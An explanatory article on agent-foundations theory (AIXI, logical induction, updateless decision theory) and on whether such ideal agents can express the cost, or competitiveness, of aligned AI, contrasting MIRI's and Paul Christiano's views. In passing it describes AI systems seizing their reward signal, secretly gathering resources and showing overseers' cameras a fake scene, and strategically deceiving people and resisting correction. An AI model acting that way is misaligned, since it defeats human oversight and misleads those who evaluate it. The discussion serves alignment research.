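# Whether theories of ideal agents can express the cost of aligned AI

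## What an ideal agent is, and what it means for aligned AI to be competitive

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a mathematically specified reasoner or decision-maker whose definition ignores how much computing it would need. For example, a perfect chess player can be defined as one that follows every legal continuation to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best outcome. No computer on Earth can do this. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, study much more general ideal agents. Their work, called agent foundations, has long centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and seeks a mathematical theory of agents as groundwork for alignment. Other alignment researchers insist that an aligned system must cost little more than an unaligned one, because otherwise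 people will build the unaligned one. It is not obvious that a theory of agents with unlimited free computing can address that requirement.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) pictures the ideal agent as a man named Alexei playing a video game. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game is on the screen, but he already knows everything that follows from each game's rules, including what the game will do when he presses a given button. This last assumption, called logical omniscience, leaves the time and computation that thinking takes out of the description. The other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she acts on. Being part of that world makes her smaller than it, so her memory cannot hold even one accurate model of it.

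Three theories of ideal agents matter most for the dispute. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far and gives more weight to those with shorter programs (a method called Solomonoff induction). It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on AIXI to define an agent that, like Emmy, is part of its own environment.

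Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can still be uncertain whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, because they haven't worked it out yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that handles this kind of uncertainty by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and continually revising them. No efficient betting strategy with limited risk could win unlimited money against the program.

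Wei Dai described updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent using this theory treats its choice as determining what its program outputs everywhere that program runs. It acts on the rule that would have looked best before it saw any evidence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this approach policy selection.

### Incomputable, hopelessly slow, and made for a budget

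People call all of these agents impractical, but the word covers several different conditions.

A task is incomputable if no program performs it, however long the program runs. Suppose an app store wanted a checker that could take any app whatever and say whether, once started, it will finish its job or run on forever. No such checker can exist. The trouble isn't speed: for every candidate checker there are apps on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer. (This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936.)

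The store could instead label every app "never finishes" and change the label the moment the app finishes. Every label would eventually be right and stay right, but a customer who reads "never finishes" couldn't tell whether the label was final. Such answers are limit computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge on them, though nobody ever knows how close the current guess is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable if it is to guide practical research. They prove that this requirement rules out AIXI in its standard form, but not a variant that settles for nearly the best action and defines the value of the future a little differently.

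Other tasks are computable but hopelessly slow. Trying every combination on a four-digit lock, at one per second, takes less than three hours. The same method works on a forty-digit lock, but it takes up to 10<sup>40</sup> seconds, which is more than 10<sup>22</sup> times the age of the universe. Chess and go are similar, as Leike and Hutter point out, since exhaustive search of the game tree would solve both. Logical induction is also a program that one could run, but Garrabrant and colleagues say that it uses its resources inefficiently, and they call their account "ultimately impractical".

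The last condition is that of a resource-bounded method, one designed to work within fixed limits on time, memory or other computing resources. For example, a driver who misses a turn needs a new route before the next junction. Engineers design navigation software for that deadline and for the modest processor in the dashboard, and they judge it by how good its routes are when time runs out. Stopping a slow method early is usually no substitute for designing a resource-bounded one. If a player stops the exhaustive chess search after three minutes, in most positions it will have reached the end of hardly any games, so the player will have almost no reason to prefer one move to another.

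Updateless decision theory fits none of these descriptions neatly, because it is not yet a complete program. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences of each possible output, but leaves open how it would work. For simplicity, he describes the choice among outputs as brute-force search, and says that a real system should use a cleverer method. No one can measure the program's running time until someone specifies the subroutine.

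No amount of computation can run an incomputable agent, so it has no computing requirement to compare with a rival's. A computable but hopelessly slow agent has a finite requirement, but an absurdly large one. Only resource-bounded agents seem to allow an ordinary comparison of the resources each needs.

### Competitiveness

An aligned system is competitive if it is nearly as capable and nearly as cheap as the best unaligned alternative. Developers pay a training cost to produce the system, and operators pay a running cost each time it answers a question or takes an action. A method can raise one of these costs much more than the other. Paying experts to check the training data raises only the training cost, while using a second AI model to vet every output mainly raises the running cost, by an amount that grows with use. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a leading advocate of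 competitiveness, argues that without it, safety would depend on everyone agreeing to accept a disadvantage.

The best-known terms for competitiveness draw a different distinction. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished product would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Performance competitiveness is therefore mainly about capability and is not the same as low running cost.

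"Microscope AI", one of the eleven proposals, illustrates the difference. Researchers train a model purely to predict data, use transparency tools to find out what it has learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves instead of having the model act. Hubinger expects that training powerful predictors will be competitive, though he is unsure about the cost of extracting what they have learned. The proposal's performance is more doubtful, because many uses of AI require a system that acts. He mentions running cost only in passing, when he notes that the scheme won't help with low-level decisions so numerous that hiring a human to make them would cost too much.

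Other writers treat cost separately. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes performance, cost and date. It rates value learning (training state-of-the-art systems to have human values) as very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost, and poor on date because it would probably take longer to get working than other proposals. Many people instead use the term "alignment tax", which the LessWrong entry *alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of making a system aligned, relative to an unaligned alternative. This includes developer time, computing and lost performance as well as money. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* splits the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment. Delay can decide a race, but it is the hardest of the three to find in a mathematical theory of agents, so the test that follows leaves it out.

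### A sentence to test the theories with

A theory can be held to the demand for competitiveness only if that demand is precise enough to prove or refute. This reference therefore uses its own version, the competitiveness statement below, which none of the parties to the dispute wrote.

> For every program in a given class with cost *r* and score *s*, the method produces an aligned program that scores at least *s* − *ε* and costs at most *c*·*r*.

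The "given class" is the comparator class, the set of rival programs against which the guarantee holds. A familiar example comes from Solomonoff induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as predicting as well as or better than "any computable predictor", up to a constant amount of error. That guarantee has a comparator class and a bound on lost performance, but no *r* or *c*. If the class contains only programs nobody would use, the guarantee is easy to satisfy and worthless. If it contains every program, it includes one that happens to have the test answers stored in it. That program scores perfectly with almost no computation, and no honest method will match it without similar luck. For alignment, the natural class is roughly the programs a competitor could build. TheTERM "for every" can also be read in two ways. Developers might give the rival program to the method as raw material,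 to be turned into an aligned equivalent, or they might ask the method to keep up with rivals it has never seen. The second is a much stronger requirement.

The overhead, *c*, is the factor by which the aligned program costs more than the benchmark it competes with. An overhead of 1 means that alignment is free. Suppose the benchmark costs 1 million dollars to train. If *c* = 1.01, the aligned system costs at most 1.01 million, of which up to 10,000 dollars is the extra cost of alignment. If *c* = 101, it costs at most 101 million, and the extra could reach 100 million. But a less scrupulous competitor with 101 million could train something far more powerful than the benchmark, and the aligned system would then have to compete with that instead.

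Because *c* is a factor, the cost it adds grows with the project. For a benchmark that costs 1 billion dollars, an overhead of 1.01 adds 10 million and an overhead of 101 adds 100 billion. A one-off expense is a smaller overhead on a larger project. If alignment required a single research programme costing 100 million dollars, the overhead would be 101 on the million-dollar system and only 1.1 on the billion-dollar one. None of these figures covers running cost, which requires applying the sentence again with its own *r* and *c*.

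The performance loss, *ε*, is how far the aligned program may fall short of the benchmark. If the benchmark solves 90 problems out of 100 and *ε* is 2, the aligned program has to solve at least 88. Accepting a larger *ε* often allows a smaller cost, *c*, so a small *c* means little without knowing its *ε*.

Without the word "aligned", the competitiveness statement would be trivial, because returning the rival program unchanged would satisfy it with *c* = 1 and *ε* = 0. If alignment were the only requirement, the statement would be nearly as trivial, since a program that does nothing is quite safe. Hubinger makes the same point when he rejects the "do nothing" proposal. He also divides alignment into two parts: outer alignment, meaning that people would like a system that really pursued its training objective, and inner alignment, meaning that training produces a system that does pursue it.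 The competitiveness statement does not define "aligned", so a theory meant to prove the statement has to supply its own definition.

### Three questions and four positions

The dispute over ideal agents is easier to follow if we separate three questions: whether a given theory can express the competitiveness statement, whether anyone can prove the statement with a tolerable *c*, and whether it matters if nobody can. A theory with no quantity for computing time or memory can't express the statement, because it has no way to represent *r*. A theorem with an overhead of 10<sup>40</sup> would express the demand but be of no use to a developer. On the third question, Demski and Garrabrant report that looking at AIXI makes them feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they want the same understanding of Emmy. Someone who values a theory for that reason may not mind much that it leaves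 out computing time and memory, but the omission matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a safe system can survive in a market.

There are four main positions. The one most closely associated with MIRI is to start with unlimited computing power and leave efficiency for later, because someone who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it. Christiano and others treat cost as part of the problem, because a safe system that is too expensive to use will not replace the dangerous ones. A broader objection is that ideal-agent theory has no bearing on deep learning, whether or not it can express cost, because results about perfect reasoners need not hold for neural networks shaped by many small training adjustments. The fourth position is to include limits on time and memory in the definition of a good agent from the start.

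## The case for solving the problem with unlimited computing first

MIRI's case for ideal agents rests on what its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls unbounded analysis, the study of programs that no physically possible computer could run. His essay *Unbounded analysis* defines an unbounded solution as a full specification of a program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing, and a bounded solution as one that would work on a real computer. His main example is chess.

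### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that seemed to play chess. He correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Even if the machine's own moves did, he added, the opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them.

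Poe's argument is completely wrong, though Yudkowsky admires it because Poe had noticed what makes chess hard for a computer, which is how quickly the possible continuations multiply. In 1950 Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess and described a program that would play perfectly. It searches the whole game tree and works backwards from the final positions, assuming that each player always picks the best move available. The opponent can choose freely among the legal moves because the program has a reply to each of them. The search is finite because the game is a draw once fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move.

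Nobody could run that program, so Shannon went on to describe programs that need less computation. They look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, for instance by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One of those ideas was alpha-beta pruning. If the program already has a safe move and finds that an alternative loses the queen for nothing, it can drop the alternative without examining the opponent's other replies. This saves a great deal of work, but it would make no sense to someone who had not yet thought of chess as a search through a tree of moves.

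Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing is confused about what the task requires, though someone who can may still be decades away from a practical solution. Part of this follows from the fact that any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one. If no program solves a problem on the unlimited computer, none solves it on the real one. He thinks AI alignment is where computer chess was in Poe's time, since nobody can write a program that would be a nice AI even on a computer too large to physically exist.

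It doesn't follow that looking for the unbounded solution first is the quickest way to a practical one. The evidence for that claim is historical. Besides chess, MIRI's researchers cite Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before general-purpose computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability a rigorous foundation after centuries of paradoxes. These examples are all successes chosen in hindsight, and nobody has counted the foundational theories that never led to practical results.

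### How to avoid fooling oneself

One danger of this method is that nobody can run the program and watch it fail. Yudkowsky therefore insists on an effective specification, one complete enough for a programmer to write it as code. He imagines a philosopher who says the ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and gives this quantity a Greek letter. A programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads the moves, and has the program choose moves at random for the time being. She doesn't discover that the philosopher never explained how to compute goodness until she gets to that module. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to notice such gaps much sooner by trying to outline the program on a whiteboard.

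The gap may be harder to spot when most of the theory is sound. AIXI assumes that the agent and the world affect each other only through observations and actions, whereas a real agent could also damage its own hardware, for example by dropping an anvil on it. A theorist might try to fix this by adding a term to AIXI's formula for the value of everything the agent's actions do to its hardware. The formula would look complete, but no one could calculate the new term even with unlimited computing, so it would no longer be an unbounded solution. Updateless decision theory, as Dai left it, has a similar gap because it doesn't specify the mathematical intuition subroutine.

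A complete specification can also be uninformative because it assumes away the hard part. Suppose an AI is about to build a more intelligent successor and wants to be sure that the successor will keep its goals. With unlimited computing, it could simulate the successor exactly, see everything it would ever do, and approve the design if the results were good. But the AI would have to be larger than the successor to simulate it, when the aim was to build something smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) similarly observe in MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that a parent able to check its successor's every action would already know what to do in every case, so the successor would not be smarter.

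Yudkowsky answers the complaint by requiring the parent to approve its successor through general reasoning, without predicting each action. He suggests having the parent search for a logical proof that the successor will behave well, with no limit on the length of the search. Nobody knew how to make even this work. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the parent would try to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor reasons in the same way. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this argument, because a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky found the failure encouraging because it meant that the simplified problem still contained something people didn't understand.

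The example also makes it harder to say that unbounded analysis ignores resources. It leaves out seconds and dollars, but here it keeps the relative size of two agents, because the problem disappears without it. Competitiveness is also relative, so a theorist could in the same way require that the aligned program use at most *c* times as much computing as its rival, though Yudkowsky does not.

Running code would catch some of these mistakes, but Yudkowsky thinks present-day algorithms are often a poor fit for problems that will arise only in much more advanced AI. He also expects stronger agents to come closer to the ideal. Early chess programs had quirks that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones just seem to play good moves. An exact specification also makes criticism harder to evade. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal,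 nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the technical agenda, turned this reasoning into a way of choosing research problems. In *MIRI's Approach*, an essay on MIRI's website (MIRI, 2015), he asks what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One example is which program to run on a Jupiter-sized computer connected to robotic factories if the only goal were to make as much diamond as possible.

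Some tasks would be easy for a computer with unlimited processing power. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. The computer could go through every program up to some length and keep those that reproduce the box's behavior so far. It could then use those programs, giving more weight to the simpler ones, to predict which answers will score well, and give those answers. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and rig the score. The method uses only the scores the programs predict, so it doesn't require any understanding of how they work inside.

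The computer isn't given a score for diamond, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and check that each is bonded to four others. But a program that correctly predicts what the cameras will record may have no part that corresponds to a carbon atom. Even if it does, the computer may later switch to a model based on quantum mechanics and have to find the diamond again. Nobody knew how to write a program that does this, even with unlimited computing.

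Soares therefore divides the open problems of AI into those that people can solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those they can't solve even in principle. He puts most AI research, including deep learning, in the first group. MIRI chose to work on the second, partly because so few people were doing so. A large, well-funded field was already working to make known methods more efficient, and MIRI's research team, which had three members at the time, would have added little to that work.

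He also says that researchers should seek a formal understanding of a problem for the concepts and methods it gives them, and that nobody needs to run the resulting algorithms. Deep Blue, for example, never computed the full game tree of chess. If he is right, a cost 10<sup>40</sup> times that of its rivals is no objection to an ideal agent, because that figure is not a forecast of what aligned AI will cost. The competitiveness statement would apply only to the practical system that somebody eventually builds with the theory's help.

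Soares says little about why the practical system should be able to run on the resources available. He suspects that a brute-force method for building world models with several levels, from people and rocks down to quantum fields, would be easier to scale down than Solomonoff induction, but he gives no estimate. He agrees that knowing how to build the right system is useless if nobody builds it. He calls this a problem of global coordination despite short-term incentives to cut corners, and says that MIRI does not focus on it.

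### Why approximation should wait

One could accept all this and still want to work on theory and practice together. Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory. They claim only that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

The argument starts from the claim that testing can't justify enough confidence in a system. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features the engineers thought relevant would never have revealed this trick. To trust a system outside its tests, people therefore need to know exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why that particular system should solve it. The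 second question has to wait until the system exists, but theorists can start on the first now.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an idealised theory helps people design and evaluate safe heuristics even if nobody can implement the theory itself. Chess again provides an example. Counting pieces is a quick way to judge a position, but without Shannon's tree a programmer could only say that it seems to work. Once we have the tree, we can say that the count estimates the result of the full search, and we can ask when that estimate is likely to be badly wrong.

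They also doubt that ordinary progress in AI would produce the theory. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it, even though the copy will make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein think that an AI with this flaw might still become smarter than any human. If so, commercial pressure to make AI more capable would not be enough to correct the flaw.

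Soares and Fallenstein's most concrete suggestion for reducing the required computation later is to have AI do it. Because people understand ideal Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, they could ask an advanced AI to find better and better approximations to it. Without that understanding, they could only ask for "good ways" to change one's mind, and could not judge the answer. People could therefore leave the efficient version to others or to a machine, as long as they had first defined what it should approximate. But this plan needs an AI that is both very capable and trustworthy before the theory has made it possible to build one. Soares and Fallenstein themselves say that no one can safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent system with incentives to deceive its programmers.

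### A perfect predictor as a replaceable part

Jessica Taylor, who was working for MIRI, proposed a more direct route from theory to practice in a 2015 online exchange. Researchers could first design a safe AI that uses Solomonoff induction to make predictions, then ask to what extent practical methods, such as deep learning, predict well enough to replace it. She compared this to ordinary programming, where people write software without worrying much about how a compiler will translate it. She admitted that such separations are sometimes imperfect. The engineer she was arguing with thought that real AI would work on entirely different principles, so a safety proof for the ideal design might be irrelevant to it.

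Taylor's proposal comes closer than the others to giving a figure for the overhead. If a rival spends 1 million dollars training a predictor, and the safe design uses the same predictor plus 50,000 dollars of other computing, then *c* for training is 1.05. The overhead for running the system could be quite different. If the safe design runs the predictor a thousand times for each decision and the rival's design runs it once, the overhead is about 1,000. A theorist who assumes unlimited computing has no reason to notice this, and could easily settle on a design that runs the predictor many times when one that runs it only a few times was available. Nothing in the theory guards against this mistake, though it might help that Taylor said she approached many of these problems expecting to have to scale the solution down eventually.

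### Treating computing as cheap

John Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, defends the same method on the ground that planners should start with the hard parts. A person driving from New York to Los Angeles doesn't plan the route around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but in an electric car might have to plan it around charging stations. Wentworth compares computing power and data to petrol stations, since both are growing fast. He says that with enough of them we basically know how to get the best possible predictions, so he doesn't count prediction among the hard parts either. He argues that researchers should therefore ask what problems would remain in an AI whose model of the world came from something like Solomonoff induction, because those are the hard ones.

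In the replies, Abram Demski of MIRI named Yudkowsky's essay as the standard reference for this argument. Donald Hobson made a different argument, that assuming unlimited computing lets researchers solve one part of a problem without solving the rest. He also expects most good practical algorithms to approach some simple ideal as computing increases, so the ideal is a sensible place to start looking for them. Brute-force search, for example, is much easier to think of than backpropagation, the method used to adjust the connections in neural networks.

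Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected that some failures might occur only with unlimited computing, and so might never affect a real system. Wentworth replied that researchers don't have to use the unlimited computing they are given. Removing a constraint can't make a problem harder, because every solution to the original problem is still available. If a failure affects only Solomonoff induction, researchers can choose another method, in which case the problem was easy.

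This reply is sound, but it only identifies some of the hard problems. A problem that remains with unlimited computing is certainly hard, but a problem that vanishes with it, such as competitiveness, may be hard too. Growth in computing power will not solve the competitiveness problem. Suppose an aligned system costs 101 times as much as the benchmark, and the price of computing then falls to a hundredth. The aligned system now costs about what the benchmark used to cost, but the benchmark is also a hundred times cheaper, so *c* is still 101 and the developer of aligned AI may still be at a disadvantage against unaligned rivals.

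### What MIRI meant to build

How much the cost of an ideal agent matters depends on whether anyone plans to build it. Cole Wyeth uses AIXI as a model of superintelligent agents and doesn't expect to implement it. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, he argues that MIRI, as he understands it, intended instead to build agents based on Bayesian decision theory, with inner workings that people could inspect and understand. He believes that many researchers close to MIRI still hope to turn their theories into working code.

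A commenter who had co-written a paper on how such research might be useful said this account of MIRI was wrong. He wrote that building reliable agents was an eventual goal in the sense that a student taking high-school physics may want to build rockets one day. He said the research itself was meant to remove confusion, and that only two of the pathways in the paper involved building agents.

MIRI's own texts mostly support the commenter. Soares's remark about not running the algorithms is hard to reconcile with a plan to implement AIXI or a similar agent. But Wyeth has a point about the ultimate aim. The longest part of the technical agenda deals with "highly reliable agent designs", and Soares expected that any highly reliable AI would need at least some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency". MIRI hoped that somebody would eventually build AI of a kind people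 understood, and it studied ideal agents to learn what there was to understand, not as drafts of that AI. The cost of running the ideal agents is therefore a weak objection to MIRI's position. The cost of the AI that people would build afterwards matters much more, and MIRI had no estimate of it.

Another comment on Wyeth's post describes a spectrum between the two aims. At one end, researchers prove theorems about the exact code of their AI. At the other, they study something like AIXI, which barely resembles the code, and hope that real AI will share some of its properties. Near the first end, they study an algorithm that another civilisation might have used, but that is impractical in ours because it can't compete with other designs. The commenter would still value this algorithm if the real code stayed close to it and there were good arguments that the differences didn't reduce safety.

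### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI dates its focus on agent foundations to 2013. It published the technical agenda in December 2014. An update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains that MIRI named the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. *New paper* (2016) announced that the second agenda would take up about half of the researchers' time.

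The larger change came in 2024, when MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long while. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* adds that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The commenter who disputed Wyeth's account similarly says that removing confusion was very slow work and that language models were advancing too quickly to wait for it. The programme thus ended more because of delay, which the competitiveness statement leaves out, than because any ideal agent needed too much computing.

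MIRI and its Agent Foundations team parted ways at the end of June 2024, and the researchers planned to continue independently. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications staff told Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisation still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

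## The case that cost is part of the alignment problem

Paul Christiano thinks researchers should count cost as part of the alignment problem from the start, and reject a safe design that is too expensive just as they would reject a dangerous one. His doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data and how much data and computing they need. He then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was at the Alignment Research Center, developing ways to align future machine-learning systems with human interests.

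### An extra cost that shrinks

Christiano points out that people can easily avoid building a dangerous AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much they have to give up. In 2017 he said that aligned systems should ideally be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build. Developers shouldn't need much more data or computing, or extra engineering for each field where they use the system, and they should be free to use whichever AI techniques work best.

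He also gave a more precise standard, under which an alignment method succeeds if its extra cost is sublinear. This means that the extra cost grows more slowly than the cost of the system, so alignment's share of resources falls towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose the extra cost in dollars is 100 times the square root of the benchmark's cost. For a benchmark that costs $1 million, alignment adds $100,000 and *c* is 1.1. At $100 million it adds $1 million and *c* is 1.01, and at $10 billion it adds $10 million and *c* is 1.001.

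This standard differs from the competitiveness statement, which uses the same *c* for every program. A method that always adds 1 per cent satisfies the statement with *c* = 1.01 but fails Christiano's standard, because its extra cost isn't sublinear. Another method could meet his standard with an overhead of 101 on every system that people can afford this century, as long as the overhead eventually fell towards 1. Any developer would prefer the first method. A useful theory therefore has to give the size of the overhead at realistic scales as well as its rate of growth.

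Christiano had two reasons for asking so much. First, researchers can usually tell when a method is plausibly competitive, but it is very hard to tell how uncompetitive the others are. If a proposal forbids some AI technique, for example, researchers can't know how much the ban will reduce competitiveness until they know how useful the technique will become, and they may be tempted to assume the loss will be bearable. Second, no developer can adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the most risk. Preventing this would take domestic regulation and international agreements. Christiano expected society to bear some cost for alignment, and he wanted researchers to keep it low because a high cost makes such agreements harder.

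### Rejecting proposals on paper

By 2021 Christiano had built the requirement into his research method. He starts from an unaligned benchmark and tries to devise an aligned algorithm to match it. He then looks for a plausible story in which the algorithm is uncompetitive or egregiously misaligned, by which he means that the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the algorithm, even if he isn't sure it would happen. If he can't find one, he makes the algorithm more detailed and tries again. He put the chance of finding a method that passes this test at 25–50 per cent.

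Christiano illustrates this with a sequence of proposals that begins with plain human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will record after any action. People score the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the AI searches for plans that will score well. But the AI may come to understand the world better than the people watching, and could then find a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to show the cameras a fake scene, which might look much better than any real outcome. Christiano rejects the proposal because it is misaligned, however efficient it may be.

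A natural remedy is to train AI assistants that point out consequences the viewers would miss. Christiano's version is called iterated amplification, and his example of how it could fail depends on cost. Suppose the AI found its model of the physical world by testing many models on video data. The model also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on someone's computer, and these predictions are worth money. The search that found the model was far more complex than anything the AI can do when it answers a question, so nobody can split the search into pieces for assistants to repeat. The assistants therefore can't tell people what is happening off camera. Developers who use the model may end up with fooled cameras again, but those who refuse to use it will lose to rivals who do. If they didn't have to compete, they could do without the model.

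Christiano's next proposal, imitative generalization, is meant to escape this dilemma. Developers search only among models that people can understand, perhaps with AI help, and pick one that people find plausible and can also use to predict the data. To test this, Christiano imagines an AI whose model describes the world entirely in atoms. A model that lets people make the same predictions would have to include all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about computers or people would make it less probable at the outset without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out, and people still couldn't tell whether someone had hacked the cameras. He noticed that this example is inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains it, but he thinks the same difficulty arises with any model that is much lower-level than human thinking or just alien to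 it. This is again a failure of alignment, and cost matters only indirectly, because it rules out the easy answer of using a model that predicts less well.

Theory alone can't settle how large the overhead of alignment will be. Christiano says that theorists might show that the aligned version of a training problem is harder by only a bounded amount, but that it matters a lot whether it is 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. He would measure the overhead in experiments and see how it changes as systems grow. He expected this applied work to need orders of magnitude more investment than the theory. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, so he wanted theory and experiment to proceed in parallel.

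### What unlimited computing hides

Jessica Taylor, who had earlier suggested treating a perfect predictor as a replaceable part, gave an example that shows why someone with Christiano's concerns might distrust a theory that starts from unlimited computing. An AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, and acquires as much power as it can while keeping the box intact. After a hundred years it asks them what to do next, and if they still aren't sure, they can take another hundred years. Another participant in the discussion suggested replacing the box with a computation that accurately simulates the people deliberating for the same period.

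With unlimited computing, the simulated century would finish immediately, so a rival who builds an AI to make as many paperclips as possible would gain nothing by leaving the people out. On a real computer, the rival might gain a great deal. If the paperclip system costs 10 million dollars and simulating one person for one year costs 1,000 dollars, then ten thousand people deliberating for a hundred years would cost 1 billion dollars, and *c* would be 101. A hundred people deliberating for one year would cost only 100,000 dollars, and *c* would be 1.01, but their answer might be much worse. The developer therefore has to trade the quality of the deliberation against its cost, a problem that doesn't arise with unlimited computing.

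Each simulation in that setting still takes a finite number of steps, so a theorist could count them and calculate a meaningful ratio between the two systems. But without a limited computing budget, no one has a reason to care about the count.

Some of this argument comes from Christiano. In 2012 he proposed to define an AI's goal by what a person would conclude after deliberating in a fairly benign simulated environment. He later recalled that he had felt this formalised the goal, but he had since moved on to methods that seemed practical for machine learning and come to see the importance of competitiveness. The dollar figures are invented, and the conclusion that a theory set in the limit omits the difficulty is reconstructed from his views.

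Two points also weaken the conclusion. A theorist can add relative cost back as a separate assumption, as with the relative size of an AI and its successor. Unlimited computing also doesn't guarantee that the box is aligned. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that people know how to reach the right values even with a great deal of time. He observed that human reasoning tends to diverge without experiments or proofs to check it, as in politics and religion. If he is right, part of the problem remains unsolved even with unlimited computing, and MIRI had good reason to study it in that setting.

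Christiano's answer to the cost of deliberation is to postpone the deliberation. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, which Taylor wrote when she no longer worked at MIRI, gives what she admits is a caricature of his strategy, in which an agent first gains influence and later uses it. An aligned agent can gain influence the same way its rivals do and differ from them only in how it uses that influence. The billion-dollar deliberation would then happen after the race, and *c* during the race could be close to 1. Taylor thinks this division roughly fits fully automated systems but not systems that include people, because power can corrupt people.

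Dai thought some decisions couldn't wait for humans. AIs might form coalitions or merge into a single system, and an aligned AI that had to consult slow humans about the terms could miss its chance while unaligned AIs went ahead. Christiano replied that simple bargains would probably capture most of the gains. Two AIs could build a joint successor that acquires resources for both, and flip a coin later to decide which one controls them. Dai objected that an agent that cares much less about a second galaxy than about its first should refuse such a gamble.

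### A recipe for turning AI into aligned AI

Taylor had earlier described the dispute between Christiano and MIRI as one about "messy" and "principled" AI. Messy AI comes from a process such as gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated adjustments, while principled AI follows a theory of good reasoning. She defines "competitive" by comparing a system with any other that people could build, aligned or not.

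On Taylor's account, MIRI's researchers want an explanation of why an AI does what it does. A program that approximates Shannon's search of the chess tree picks its moves for reasons that an idealised person could share. If developers instead train a neural network to predict mathematical facts, the question of how to reason about unproved mathematics remains, hidden inside the network. Taylor checked with Soares that intuitions like these were among his main ones.

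As Taylor describes Christiano's view, there are so few safety researchers that they are unlikely to invent a more capable kind of AI than the rest of the field, so they need a way to direct whatever kind works best towards human values. If an unaligned system is capable for some reason, they should try to build an aligned one that is capable for the same reason, or find out why they can't. Taylor was somewhat optimistic about this plan, but thought that if it failed, the likely cause would be a hidden "universal quantifier", the same "for every" that appears in the competitiveness statement. Finding one good AI may be far easier than finding an aligned counterpart for every bad one.

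Dai tested that point in the comments on her account. Christiano had said he wanted a way to turn an arbitrary AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of work, however large the AI. Dai replied that if he really meant any AI, such a transformation obviously didn't exist. Christiano conceded that a fixed amount was too strong and restated the goal. For a given research programme, such as the search for better deep-learning models and training algorithms to run on ever larger hardware, he wanted a recipe that uses the programme's intermediate products to build a benign AI as good as the programme's own, with a sublinear amount of extra effort. He expected such recipes to exist for some programmes and to be demonstrably impossible for others, and people would then have to treat those other programmes with care.

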